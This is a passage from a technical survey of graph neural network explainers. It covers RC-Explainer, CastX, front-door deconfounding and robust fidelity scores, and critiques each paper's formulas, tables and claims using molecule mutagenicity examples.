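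The bonus usually outweighs the gain. Changing the bonus from $-1$ to $+1$ adds 2 nats to the reward. With a weight of 0.9, an edge would have to raise the probability of the predicted class more than ninefold to add as much. The reward therefore mainly favours reaching the right class in as few steps as possible.

### The policy network

The policy network, which picks the next edge, scores each remaining edge in three steps:

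1. A second GNN, separate from the target GNN, processes the full graph and produces a vector for every node. A small network combines the vectors of an edge's two endpoints, and any features of the edge itself, into a vector for the edge.
2. A readout combines the vectors of the nodes in the chosen subgraph into one vector.
3. Another small network turns the edge vector and the subgraph vector into a score. There is a separate network for each class, so a nitrogen–oxygen bond can score highly as evidence for "mutagenic" and poorly as evidence for "non-mutagenic".

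A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Once trained, the policy network needs only the predicted class from the target GNN, so, like Gem's auto-encoder, it can explain a new graph without testing any deletions.

This design makes it hard to pick the bond that completes a group. Like Gem's auto-encoder, it can't distinguish the two nitro groups of 1,4-dinitrobenzene, so all four nitrogen–oxygen bonds have the same edge vector. After the agent chooses one of them, the subgraph vector is the same for every candidate, so the chosen bond's partner and the two bonds in the other group get identical scores, even if only the partner would raise the target GNN's output. Wang and colleagues show a molecule with two nitro groups in which the agent first takes one nitrogen–oxygen bond from each group and then completes both groups. They present this as evidence that the agent recognises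 groups of cooperating edges, but a policy that just favours nitrogen–oxygen bonds could produce the same sequence.

### Training with REINFORCE

The agent either adds an edge or leaves it out, so there is no slope from the reward back to the policy network's weights. Wang and colleagues use REINFORCE, a method that samples an action and then adjusts its probability according to the reward. The training objective is

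$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{G}\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[R(G_{k-1}, e_k)\,\ln P_\phi(e_k \mid G_{k-1}, \hat{y})\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy network's weights and $P_\phi$ for the probability it gives the chosen edge.

Suppose the agent has chosen one nitrogen–oxygen bond in nitromethane, and the policy gives the second nitrogen–oxygen bond a probability of 0.4 and the carbon–nitrogen bond 0.6. If the agent samples the second nitrogen–oxygen bond, the reward is 1.937. The slope of $\ln P_\phi$ with respect to that bond's score is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, so training raises its score in proportion to $1.937 \times 0.6 = 1.16$ and lowers the carbon–nitrogen bond's score by the same amount. If the agent samples the carbon–nitrogen bond, the reward is $0.259 - 1 = -0.741$, and training lowers that bond's score in proportion to $0.741 \times 0.4 = 0.30$. Both updates make the second nitrogen–oxygen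 bond more likely to be chosen.

The usual form of REINFORCE multiplies the log-probability of an action by the sum of all rewards that follow it, so the action gets credit for the later rewards it leads to. Wang and colleagues' formula uses only the immediate reward. In the example with edges $a$, $b$ and $c$, the reward is $-0.913$ for choosing $c$ first and $-1$ for choosing $a$ first, so the agent learns to start with $c$, as the greedy search does. Training on many molecules may partly correct this. If nitrogen–oxygen bonds bring large rewards as second choices, the policy network may also score them higher as first choices, because it uses the same weights at every step.

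### RC-Explainer's experiments

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested RC-Explainer on the mutagenicity data and two other datasets. REDDIT-MULTI-5K contains 4,999 social networks from question-and-answer communities on five topics. The other dataset contains 4,443 scene graphs from Visual Genome, each representing a photograph with objects as nodes and relations such as "on" as edges. The scene graphs are classified as stadium, street, farm, surfing or forest.

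| | Mutagenicity | REDDIT-MULTI-5K | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nodes | 30 | 509 | 35 |
| Average edges | 31 | 595 | 18 |
| Target GNN | GIN | k-GNN | APPNP |
| Target GNN's accuracy | 0.806 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

They trained the explainers on 80% of each dataset, tuned them on 10% and averaged the results of five runs on the remaining 10%. The main measure is accuracy on the sufficiency test when the explainer keeps 10% of the edges, which is about four bonds in a typical molecule and two edges in a typical scene graph. They also report the area under the accuracy curve (AUC) from 10% to 100% of the edges. This AUC differs from the one in the OrphicX experiments, which measured how well a method ranked planted edges.

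| Explainer | Mutagenicity, 10% | REDDIT, 10% | Visual Genome, 10% | Mutagenicity, AUC | REDDIT, AUC | Visual Genome, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-Explainer | 0.986 | 0.472 | 0.976 | 0.964 | 0.521 | 0.901 |
| CXPlain | 0.868 | 0.279 | 0.578 | 0.886 | 0.439 | 0.775 |
| PGExplainer | 0.674 | 0.175 | 0.580 | 0.899 | 0.412 | 0.757 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.607 | 0.125 | 0.735 | 0.872 | 0.429 | 0.802 |
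| PGM-Explainer | 0.603 | 0.300 | 0.535 | 0.737 | 0.377 | 0.754 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.608 | 0.158 | 0.894 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.917 |

Grad-CAM, a gradient method that also uses values from inside the network, has the highest AUC on Visual Genome. Wang and colleagues suggest that node features matter more than edges in this dataset. For example, a picture of a road may be enough to identify a street.

The paper's discussion of its results doesn't always match its table. The text gives the AUC on REDDIT-MULTI-5K as 0.901, close to ideal, but the table has 0.521 for that dataset and 0.901 for Visual Genome. The text also gives RC-Explainer's improvement over the best baseline at 10% of the REDDIT edges as 25.51%, while the table's figures, 0.472 and 0.300, imply 57%. The claim that causal explainers generally beat the others fails on Visual Genome, where CXPlain and PGM-Explainer have two of the lowest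 scores at 10%.

The mutagenicity result is strong even though part of the test is easy. Small fragments such as a carbon–hydrogen bond lead the network to predict "non-mutagenic", so almost any fragment without a nitro group could explain a non-mutagenic prediction. But molecules predicted to be mutagenic make up about 55% of the data, and even if every failure came from them, the accuracy on those molecules would be about 97%.

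However, RC-Explainer had an advantage because its reward includes a bonus of 1 that depends on whether the subgraph receives the predicted class, the same thing the accuracy measure counts. Wang and colleagues' settings show that they also tried binary and cross-entropy rewards, but they don't report the accuracy of either. They don't compare RC-Explainer with the exhaustive greedy search, so the results don't show how much, if at all, using the faster policy network reduces accuracy.

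Adding edges did not always raise RC-Explainer's accuracy on the mutagenicity data. Its average accuracy over the whole curve, 0.964, is below its accuracy with 10% of the edges, even though accuracy must reach 1 when the explanation contains the entire graph. Some edges added after the important ones must have changed the prediction, although Wang and colleagues say that such edges have a negligible effect.

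### Contrastivity and the sanity check

Two further tests compare edge rankings. Contrastivity is the absolute value of the rank correlation between an explainer's edge scores for the predicted class and its scores for another class. A low value means that the explainer gives different explanations for different classes. The sanity check computes the same correlation between the explainer's scores for the trained target GNN and its scores for an untrained copy with random weights. If the two rankings are similar, the explanation can't depend much on what the network learned.

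| | Mutagenicity | REDDIT-MULTI-5K | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastivity | 0.311 (2nd of 7) | 0.481 (4th) | 0.306 (1st) |
| Sanity check | 0.248 (3rd of 7) | 0.465 (4th) | 0.309 (2nd) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that RC-Explainer safely passes the sanity check, but they set no threshold for passing. Both tests can expose a bad explainer, but neither can show that an explainer is good. Two random rankings of 31 edges have an average absolute correlation of about 0.15, so an explainer that ranked edges at random would have better contrastivity on the mutagenicity data than all seven methods. Wang and colleagues explain the contrastivity scores by saying that RC-Explainer picks edges at random after the important ones, which could raise the correlation. This is doubtful, because random choices would normally lower it.

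The appendix also lists different target networks. It gives a GCN for the Reddit data instead of a k-GNN, omits settings for Visual Genome, and includes settings for a dataset called BA3-motif that does not appear in the results.

### Running time

RC-Explainer took 0.68 seconds per molecule and 0.34 seconds per scene graph, while GNNExplainer took 2.57 and 2.71 seconds. On the Reddit networks, RC-Explainer was slower, taking 23.8 seconds compared with GNNExplainer's 2.14. PGExplainer took less than 0.03 seconds on all three datasets.

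The policy network avoids running the target GNN on every candidate, but it must still score every remaining edge at every step. Ranking all the edges takes 496 scores for a graph with 31 edges and about 177,000 for one with 595. Wang and colleagues suggest discarding unpromising edges before the search begins. *CI-GNN* (2023), which introduced a graph network for psychiatric diagnosis from brain data, reported that RC-Explainer needed more computation than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer or its own method.

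### CastX

Yu and colleagues presented CastX at the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026. It keeps RC-Explainer's reinforcement learning but starts with the full graph and at each step removes the edge that seems to matter least. It also measures each removal on several slightly different versions of the graph and averages the results.

Starting from the full graph solves the problem with $a$, $b$ and $c$. Deleting $a$ or $b$ lowers the probability from 0.91 to 0.11, and deleting $c$ lowers it only to 0.90, so the search deletes $c$ first and keeps the pair. Pruning can fail in other cases. Suppose edge $a$ alone is enough for the prediction, and $b$, $c$ and $d$ together are also enough. No single deletion from the full graph then changes the output, and if the search happens to delete $a$ first, it can no longer find the one-edge explanation.

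To make the different versions, CastX randomly adds and removes edges in the original graph. Yu and colleagues call the result a control group and say that it preserves properties such as connectivity and the distribution of node degrees. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average ITE in a group whose members have something in common. For $M$ edited copies $G_1, \dots, G_M$, the CATE of deleting edge $e$ is

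$$\mathrm{CATE}(e) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(\hat{y} \mid G_i)\,\ln\frac{p(\hat{y} \mid G_i \setminus \{e\})}{p(\hat{y} \mid G_i)}$$

CastX averages an edge's effect only over variants of the molecule it is explaining, so the average measures how well the effect persists when other parts of that molecule change slightly. It doesn't describe a pattern across different molecules. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a carbon–carbon bond has an effect of 0.35 in the original molecule but an average effect of only 0.03, so CastX removes it.

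Connectivity is hard to preserve in molecules. A connected graph with 30 atoms needs at least 29 bonds, so a typical molecule with 31 bonds can lose at most two and stay connected. Yu and colleagues tried keeping each edge with a probability of 0.8 or 0.9, which removes three to six bonds on average. CastX can add up to three edges to a copy, which may reconnect some pieces but can also give a hydrogen atom two bonds.

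The reward is the CATE minus a penalty for variance across the copies, with 1 added or subtracted depending on the class of the pruned graph. In the printed formula, this last term depends on the true label, which causes the same problem with misclassified molecules as in Gem. Unlike the RC-Explainer formula, the training objective includes later rewards, up to eight steps ahead in the settings Yu and colleagues tried. The agent can therefore learn to avoid a deletion that looks harmless at first but lowers later rewards.

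### The argument for averaging

Yu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that effects averaged over many graphs are more faithful and more reliable than single-graph effects. They write the network's output on graph $i$ as $g(S) + \varepsilon_i$, where $g(S)$ depends on a pattern $S$ that all the graphs share and $\varepsilon_i$ is individual variation with a mean of zero. They argue that deleting an edge changes only $\varepsilon_i$, so a single-graph effect is pure noise, which averaging removes.

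This argument assumes that the deleted edge lies outside the shared pattern. If the edge is part of a nitro group and the network relies on nitro groups, deleting it changes $g(S)$ as well. If the argument applied to every edge, every edge would have an average effect of zero, and CastX could not tell the important edges from the rest.

For the variance of the average, they assume that each effect has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of effects has correlation $\rho$. This gives

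$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{M} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\rho\sigma^2$$

As $M$ grows, the first term disappears but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, so extra copies cannot reduce the variance below that level. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is:

| Copies | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Yu and colleagues also say that the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, which is true only if the effects are uncorrelated. Copies that share most of their edges normally have similar effects, so the correlation is likely to be high over a collection of molecules.

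If the molecule is fixed, only the edits are random, so the copies are independent and the average effect across them converges as their number grows. But a deletion's effect on the original molecule is not random, so averaging replaces an exact answer about that molecule with an estimate about its edited copies. This does not remove measurement error, but it may still be useful if the network's response to the original is a quirk that disappears after a trivial change.

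Deleting an edge can raise the probability of the predicted class if the edge was evidence against it, although Yu and colleagues state that the effect of a deletion is never positive. For example, if removing a bond raises the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.80 to 0.90, the effect is $0.8\ln(0.90/0.80) = +0.094$. CastX removes the edge with the highest effect, which is meant to be the one closest to zero. When some effects are positive, it first removes the edges that count most strongly against the prediction, so the explanation can make the network look more certain than it was.

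### The permutation test

CastX finally tests whether each edge's average effect differs from zero. The null hypothesis is that the edge has no effect. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate the network's information about the predicted class on each copy, with and without the edge.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two averages.
3. Mix all the values together, split them at random into two equal groups and calculate the difference again. Repeat this many times.
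4. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the original one. If it is below 0.1, keep the edge. Otherwise, remove it.

Each copy appears twice, once with the edge and once without, but step 3 ignores these pairs. As a result, differences among the copies can hide a consistent effect. Suppose there are five copies, and for simplicity take probabilities instead of information values:

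| Copy | With the edge | Without the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Deleting the edge lowers the probability by 0.05 in every copy. Of the 252 ways to split the ten values into two groups of five, 202 give a difference at least that large, so the p-value is 0.80 and CastX removes the edge. A paired test would swap the two values only within each copy. Of the 32 combinations of swaps, two give a difference as large as the original, so the p-value would be 0.06 and CastX would keep the edge.

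Running many tests causes the opposite error. If 31 bonds have no effect and the threshold is 0.1, a correctly calibrated test would keep about three of them by chance. Ignoring the pairs makes the test more cautious and probably lowers that number, but there is no guarantee that the two faults cancel out.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the test by pruning one molecule. Over four steps, CastX removes two carbon–hydrogen bonds, a carbon–carbon bond and a carbon–nitrogen bond, with average effects between −0.001 and −0.007 and p-values from 0.12 to 0.78. The next candidate, an oxygen–nitrogen bond, has an effect of −0.06 and a p-value of 0.076, so CastX keeps it. A standard Bonferroni correction for just these five tests would lower the threshold to 0.02, and the bond would fail. The size of its effect, more than eight times that of any other bond tested, is better evidence for keeping it than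 the p-value.

A p-value also depends on the number of copies, which the experimenter chooses. Any nonzero average effect becomes significant with enough copies, and a large effect may not be significant with only a few. A threshold on the size of the effect would avoid this problem.

### CastX's results

Yu and colleagues tested CastX on the same three datasets as RC-Explainer. To find out what averaging adds, they also ran a version that uses single-graph effects.

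| | Mutagenicity | REDDIT-MULTI-5K | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, single-graph effects | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| AUC, averaged effects | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy with 20% of edges, single-graph | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy with 20% of edges, averaged | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Contrastivity, single-graph (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Contrastivity, averaged | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

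Averaging helped on every measure, but it raised the AUC by only 0.02 or 0.03. The figures are averages of five runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied. Contrastivity improved more, though a random ranking would also do well on it. Yu and colleagues credit the permutation test with part of CastX's success, but they did not run CastX without it. They also didn't test a version that adds edges, so the effect of removing them instead is unknown.

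Another experiment measured how far each explainer's AUC fell when 10% more edges were added at random or 10% were removed. On Visual Genome, CastX lost 1.01% under both changes. Across the datasets, the baselines lost an average of 3.47% with added edges and 5.21% with missing ones. The test favors CastX because these changes closely resemble the random edits it makes to its copies of the graph during training.

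### CiRLExplainer and CIExplainer++

Hu, Wu and Qian's CiRLExplainer (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, and Yu and colleagues group it with the methods that rely on single-graph effects. In their experiments, its AUC was 0.94 on the mutagenicity data, 0.54 on REDDIT-MULTI-5K and 0.79 on Visual Genome. On the first two datasets, it did slightly better than the single-graph version of CastX and came within 0.01 of the full method, so averaging seems less important than the ablation alone suggests. Both versions of CastX scored much higher than CiRLExplainer on Visual Genome.

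Caldas, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CIExplainer++*, perturb the graph to look for the subgraph with the greatest causal effect on the prediction, defined in terms of potential outcomes. A second component, G2TeXplainer, turns the subgraph into a written explanation. They measure intersection over union, the number of elements shared by the explanation and a reference answer divided by the number that appear in either. If each has six edges and they share four, the score is $4/8$, or 50%. CIExplainer scored 92.9% on BA-Shapes and 93.3% on Tree-Grid, a tree with grids attached, but only 17.5% on the molecules in MUTAG. On average it took 0.55 seconds per node on artificial data.

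## Reduced graphs unlike the training data, and the causal reading of the score

A typical molecule in the mutagenicity data has 30 atoms and 31 bonds. If an explainer keeps three of those bonds, the target GNN receives at most six atoms, most of them with a single neighbour. Carbon forms four bonds, but a carbon atom in the reduced graph may have only one. The training data contain nothing like this fragment, so it is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the network's accuracy on ordinary molecules is a poor guide to its behaviour here.

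A change in output can therefore have two sources. Let $v(G_s)$ be the network's output on the candidate subgraph alone, and let $u(G_s)$ be its average output on realistic full graphs that contain the candidate. Then

$$v(G) - v(G_s) = \big[v(G) - u(G_s)\big] + \big[u(G_s) - v(G_s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the evidence in the rest of the graph, and the second is the effect of the input's strangeness. Suppose the output is 0.90 on the full molecule, 0.30 on the fragment, and 0.80 on average for realistic molecules that contain the fragment. Lost evidence then accounts for 0.10 of the total fall of 0.60, and strangeness for the other 0.50. Running the network on the fragment gives only the total fall, without showing how it splits between the two.

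The problem is mildest for Gem's initial scores, which come from deleting one bond in 31, and worst for RC-Explainer, whose first runs use a single bond. CastX starts from the full graph, but its accuracy test still runs the network on a small remnant. Searching for the highest-scoring fragment can also make the problem worse, because the search favours any fragment whose score is raised by the network's errors.

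### RC-Explainer's failure cases

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reduced graphs can have unusual sizes and degrees, or violate rules such as those of chemistry, which would make the effect estimates unreliable. They illustrate the problem with two scene graphs from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs.

With 10% of the edges, RC-Explainer picks "light on road" for a street scene and "surfboard on water" for a surfing scene, and these edges nearly recover the network's predictions. At 20%, it adds another "light on road" edge to the street scene and "footprint on sand" to the surfing scene. Such edges are common in these scenes, but Wang and colleagues regard them as redundant or spurious. The new edges also don't connect to the earlier ones, which they say takes the subgraph out of the original distribution. They suggest that cases like these explain a steep drop in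 accuracy between 10% and 20% of the edges.

However, disconnection is a doubtful explanation. The scene graphs average 35 nodes and 18 edges, and connecting 35 nodes takes at least 34 edges, so a typical full graph is already in 17 or more pieces. Unusual size doesn't fit the pattern either, because the subgraph with 20% of the edges is closer to full size than the one with 10%. Wang and colleagues did not test other explanations, such as the added edges counting as evidence for another class.

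### Distribution shift as a confounder

All six of RC-Explainer's developers also worked on a remedy, presented in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts with a network that correctly assigned the class "house" to a tree with a five-node house attached. When given only the house, the network assigned that class a probability of 0.21. It assigned 0.70 to a different subgraph that contained less of the relevant pattern.

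They describe the deletion test with a causal diagram:

$$G \to G_s \leftarrow D, \qquad\qquad G_s \to Y \leftarrow D$$

$G$ is the full graph, $G_s$ the candidate subgraph, $Y$ the prediction and $D$ the distribution shift. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues explain that $D$ combines the training data, the network's weights and the explainer. The weights can influence which subgraph the explainer selects, and they also determine how the network responds to it. $D$ is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can make $G_s$ and $Y$ vary together even if $G_s$ has no effect on $Y$.

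The usual remedy is to hold the confounder $D$ constant, but $D$ can't be measured. Wu and colleagues instead use the front-door adjustment, a method from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. The textbook example is the effect of smoking on cancer when an unmeasured gene might influence both. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, researchers can estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, and combine the two estimates.

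In the graph version, the part of the tar is played by a surrogate graph $G_s^*$, which contains the candidate and fills in the rest to resemble a graph from the training data. The formula is

$$P(Y \mid do(G_s = g_s)) = \sum_{g^*} P(g^* \mid g_s) \sum_{g'} P(Y \mid g^*, g')\,P(g')$$

- $P(g^* \mid g_s)$ is the probability of filling out the candidate $g_s$ to the full graph $g^*$.
- $P(Y \mid g^*, g')$ is the probability of the prediction when the surrogate is $g^*$ and the subgraph is $g'$.
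- $P(g')$ is the overall frequency of the subgraph $g'$.

The outer sum averages over possible surrogates. The inner sum averages over subgraphs, weighting each one by its overall frequency, and is meant to remove the remaining confounding between the surrogate and the prediction.

For a fixed network, though, the inner sum has nothing to remove. The network receives only $g^*$, so its output is the same whichever subgraph $g^*$ came from. Writing that output as $v(g^*)$, the formula reduces to

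$$\sum_{g^*} P(g^* \mid g_s)\,v(g^*)$$

This is the plain average over filled-in inputs that FIDO, an earlier explainer for images, uses. Wu and colleagues call FIDO's estimate biased under their causal assumptions, but the two agree whenever $g^*$ determines the output. (The inner sum also includes impossible pairs, since a surrogate must contain the subgraph it came from.)

Suppose a fragment has three possible completions, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the network's outputs for them are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The fragment's score is

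$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.825$$

even if the network's output on the fragment alone is 0.30.

### Filling a subgraph out to a full graph

Wu and colleagues train a conditional variational graph auto-encoder to produce the surrogates. Its encoder applies GNNs to the full graph and the subgraph, and uses the results to draw a random vector for each node. Its decoder takes the vectors of two nodes and gives the probability of an edge between them. Sampling from these probabilities can produce edges that are not in the original graph.

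One loss term trains the generator to restore edges in randomly broken graphs. A second pulls together the representations of graphs in the same class and pushes different classes apart. A third, from a discriminator, pushes the generator towards realistic graphs.

The repair is limited because the encoder also reads the full graph, so the surrogate could contain evidence that the deletion was supposed to withhold. Wu and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that the generator can only add edges between nodes already in the explanation. If the explanation is a nitro group, which has one nitrogen and two oxygens, the only edge it can add is a bond between the oxygens.

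They tested the method on three datasets, none of them molecular:

- TR3 has 3,000 artificial graphs, each a tree with a house, cycle or crane pattern attached.
- MNIST superpixels has 70,000 handwritten digits, each converted to a graph of 75 image patches.
- Graph-SST2 has sentences from film reviews, with words as nodes.

For each dataset, they ranked six explainers by the scores of their explanations, once with plain deletion and once with filling in, and compared both rankings with a reference. For TR3 and MNIST, the reference was the share of selected edges that belonged to the pattern or digit. For Graph-SST2, it came from 70 volunteers who chose the best explanations.

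| | TR3 | MNIST superpixels | Graph-SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the reference, plain deletion | 0.011 | −0.142 | 0.657 |
| Rank correlation with the reference, filling in | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.714 |
| Score of the full graph | 0.958 | 0.982 | – |
| Score of the true pattern alone | 0.438 | 0.408 | – |
| Score of the true pattern after filling in | 0.603 | 0.552 | – |

With six explainers, a correlation of 0.943 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent explainers. Plain deletion failed on TR3 because the network classified many fragments as "cycle", whatever they contained.

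The MNIST scores offer some support for the worry about searching. Causal screening, the greedy search that preceded RC-Explainer, had the highest deletion score, 32.2%, but only 19.5% of its edges belonged to the digit. GNNExplainer had the highest share of digit edges, 57.8%, but a deletion score of 17.0%.

The filled-in graphs are still far from normal. Filling in recovered only about a third of the score lost by isolating the true pattern on TR3, and a quarter on MNIST. On MNIST, the six explainers' filled-in scores were all between 10.77% and 12.27%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Two of them differed by 0.01 percentage points, so the near-perfect ranking depends on very small differences. On the film reviews, filling in barely changed the ranking, but it could change individual scores considerably. For one negative review, an explanation containing "weak"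 and "n't funny" scored 0.385 on its own and 0.913 when averaged over 50 filled-in graphs.

### Whether a fixed network needs an adjustment

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had already argued for a different causal diagram. They distinguish an object's real features from the inputs, which are the numbers someone enters into a model. Normally the features determine the inputs, and the inputs determine the output. An experimenter who sets an input by hand breaks its link to the object's features, which removes any confounding. The only causal knowledge required is that the inputs cause the output.

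Their argument is about what should replace a dropped feature when computing Shapley values. Suppose a model has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and it outputs the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the two inputs are always equal. For an object with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the output is 0.5 above its average.

If the explainer drops $x_1$ and draws a replacement from cases where $x_2 = 1$, the replacement is always 1. The Shapley value then gives each input 0.25, although the model ignores $x_2$. If the explainer draws the replacement from the overall distribution of $x_1$, then $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0. Janzing and colleagues conclude that an explainer should draw replacements independently of the features it keeps.

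They also compared the two approaches on linear models, including models of smartphone sensor data, and found smaller errors with independent draws. But the correct answers in these tests followed a formula that independent draws satisfy by construction, so the case for independent draws depends mostly on the conceptual argument.

This reasoning removes the confounder from Wu and colleagues' diagram. The target GNN's weights are fixed during an explanation, so they can't make two other things vary together. $D$ could be a confounder in a study of many networks with different weights, but an explainer examines only one. When an experimenter sets the input to $G_s$, the effect on the output is whatever the network computes for $G_s$, and the deletion score measures that effect exactly.

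This doesn't dispose of the OOD objection, because an exact measurement can still answer the wrong question. Deletion and filling in estimate different quantities:

| | Deletion | Filling in |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Output on the candidate alone | Average output on plausible graphs containing the candidate |
| Depends on | The target GNN | The target GNN and the generator |
| Main risk | The input's strangeness drives the output | The generator supplies evidence that the candidate lacks |

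Deletion is the right method for learning how a network responds to fragments, but there is reason to prefer filling in the deleted parts to learn which bonds the network relies on in real molecules, if the generator is good enough.

Janzing and colleagues do not endorse deletion either. They replace dropped features with values drawn from the data, whereas deletion always replaces a bond with "no bond". Their approach also produces inputs that never occur, such as $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$ in the example above. That is harmless when the function is known to be $x_1$, but a trained network might give any output on an input so unlike its training data.

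Filling in has the opposite problem, because a realistic generator reproduces the correlations in the data. Wang and colleagues note that nitrogen–carbon bonds often occur next to nitro groups, and they criticise a gradient method for ranking such a bond first. Suppose a generator completes such a bond with a nitro group 80% of the time, and that the network's output is 0.90 with the group and 0.20 without it. The bond's score becomes

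$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.76$$

The nitrogen–carbon bond has received credit that belongs to the nitro group, just as the ignored input $x_2$ received half the credit for $x_1$. A different generator would give the bond a different score, even with the same network.

### Deleting a random part of the graph

Another way to reduce strangeness is to delete less. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, modify the necessity and sufficiency tests so that most of the graph usually survives. Let $E_\alpha(S)$ be a random selection from the edges in $S$, in which each edge appears with probability $\alpha$. With $p(y \mid G)$ as the probability of the class label $y$, the robust scores are

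$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid G) - p(y \mid G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(G_s))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid G) - p(y \mid G_s \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus G_s))\big]$$

The first score tests necessity by deleting a random part of the explanation, so a higher value is better. The second tests sufficiency by keeping the explanation and a random part of the complement, so a lower value is better. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary deletion tests. If $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, both scores are zero for every explanation because the graph never changes.

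Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. If the explanation contains four of a molecule's 31 bonds, the ordinary sufficiency test leaves those four, while the robust version leaves 28 on average.

They prove that the difference between the two scores ranks explanations correctly under certain conditions, for large graphs and a classifier that makes few errors. The proof assumes a particular rate at which the classifier degrades on unfamiliar graphs. If $d$ is the number of edges by which a graph differs from the nearest typical one, the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier with probability

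$$\Big(\frac{1}{d+1}\Big)^{\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, this is 76% for a graph three edges away and 51% for a graph 27 edges away. Zheng and colleagues don't measure whether real GNNs degrade this way.

The experiments used datasets with known patterns and explanations of varying quality, made by removing some of the pattern's edges and adding others from outside it. They tested whether each score got worse as the explanation moved further from the true pattern. The ideal correlation with this distance is −1 for the necessity score and +1 for the sufficiency score.

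| Target GNN and dataset | Necessity, ordinary | Necessity, robust | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, MUTAG molecules | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG molecules | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |

The robust scores were nearly perfect in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset tested. In the eighth, the GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions of the score ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GINs, which were designed for whole graphs, may generalise poorly to classifying nodes in this dataset.

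On the molecules, ordinary deletion worked well with the GIN and badly with the GCN, possibly because deleting an edge in a GCN also changes the weights of the remaining messages, which doesn't happen in a GIN. The severity of the OOD problem evidently depends on the network as well as the number of edges deleted.

The correlations come from explanations that are missing different amounts of the pattern but have the same proportion of unrelated edges added, so they don't test whether the scores penalise unnecessary edges. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that all these scores ignore the size of the explanation, so the whole graph gets the best score.

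Gentle deletion also gives a weak signal. If the explanation is a pair of nitrogen–oxygen bonds and each has a 10% chance of deletion, 81% of runs delete neither. Only 1% delete both, so the necessity score will be close to zero if either bond alone is enough for the prediction.

### Fine-tuning a copy of the network

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, argue that random deletion is only a partial solution, because some models give unreliable outputs even after small changes. They first make a copy of the model and fine-tune it on inputs with random parts missing, up to a proportion $\beta$ of the whole. They then score explanations on the copy and never delete more than that proportion. For a graph with $n$ edges and an explanation of $k$ edges, the proportions to delete from the explanation and from its complement would be

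$$\alpha^+ = \min\Big(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}}, \frac{\beta n}{k}\Big), \qquad\qquad \alpha^- = \min\Big(\alpha^-_{\text{orig}}, \frac{\beta n}{n-k}\Big)$$

where $\alpha^+_{\text{orig}}$ and $\alpha^-_{\text{orig}}$ are the proportions the experimenter would otherwise choose. In a molecule with 30 bonds, $\beta = 0.1$ sets a limit of three deletions. If the explanation has four bonds and both chosen proportions are 0.5, the necessity test deletes two of the four. The sufficiency test would delete 13 of the other 26, but the limit reduces this to three.

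An older method, ROAR, retrains the model separately for each explainer, on data with that explainer's chosen features removed. The shape of the missing region may leak the class to the retrained model. F-Fidelity avoids this leak by fine-tuning on data with random parts removed, and it needs only one fine-tuned copy of the model for all explainers.

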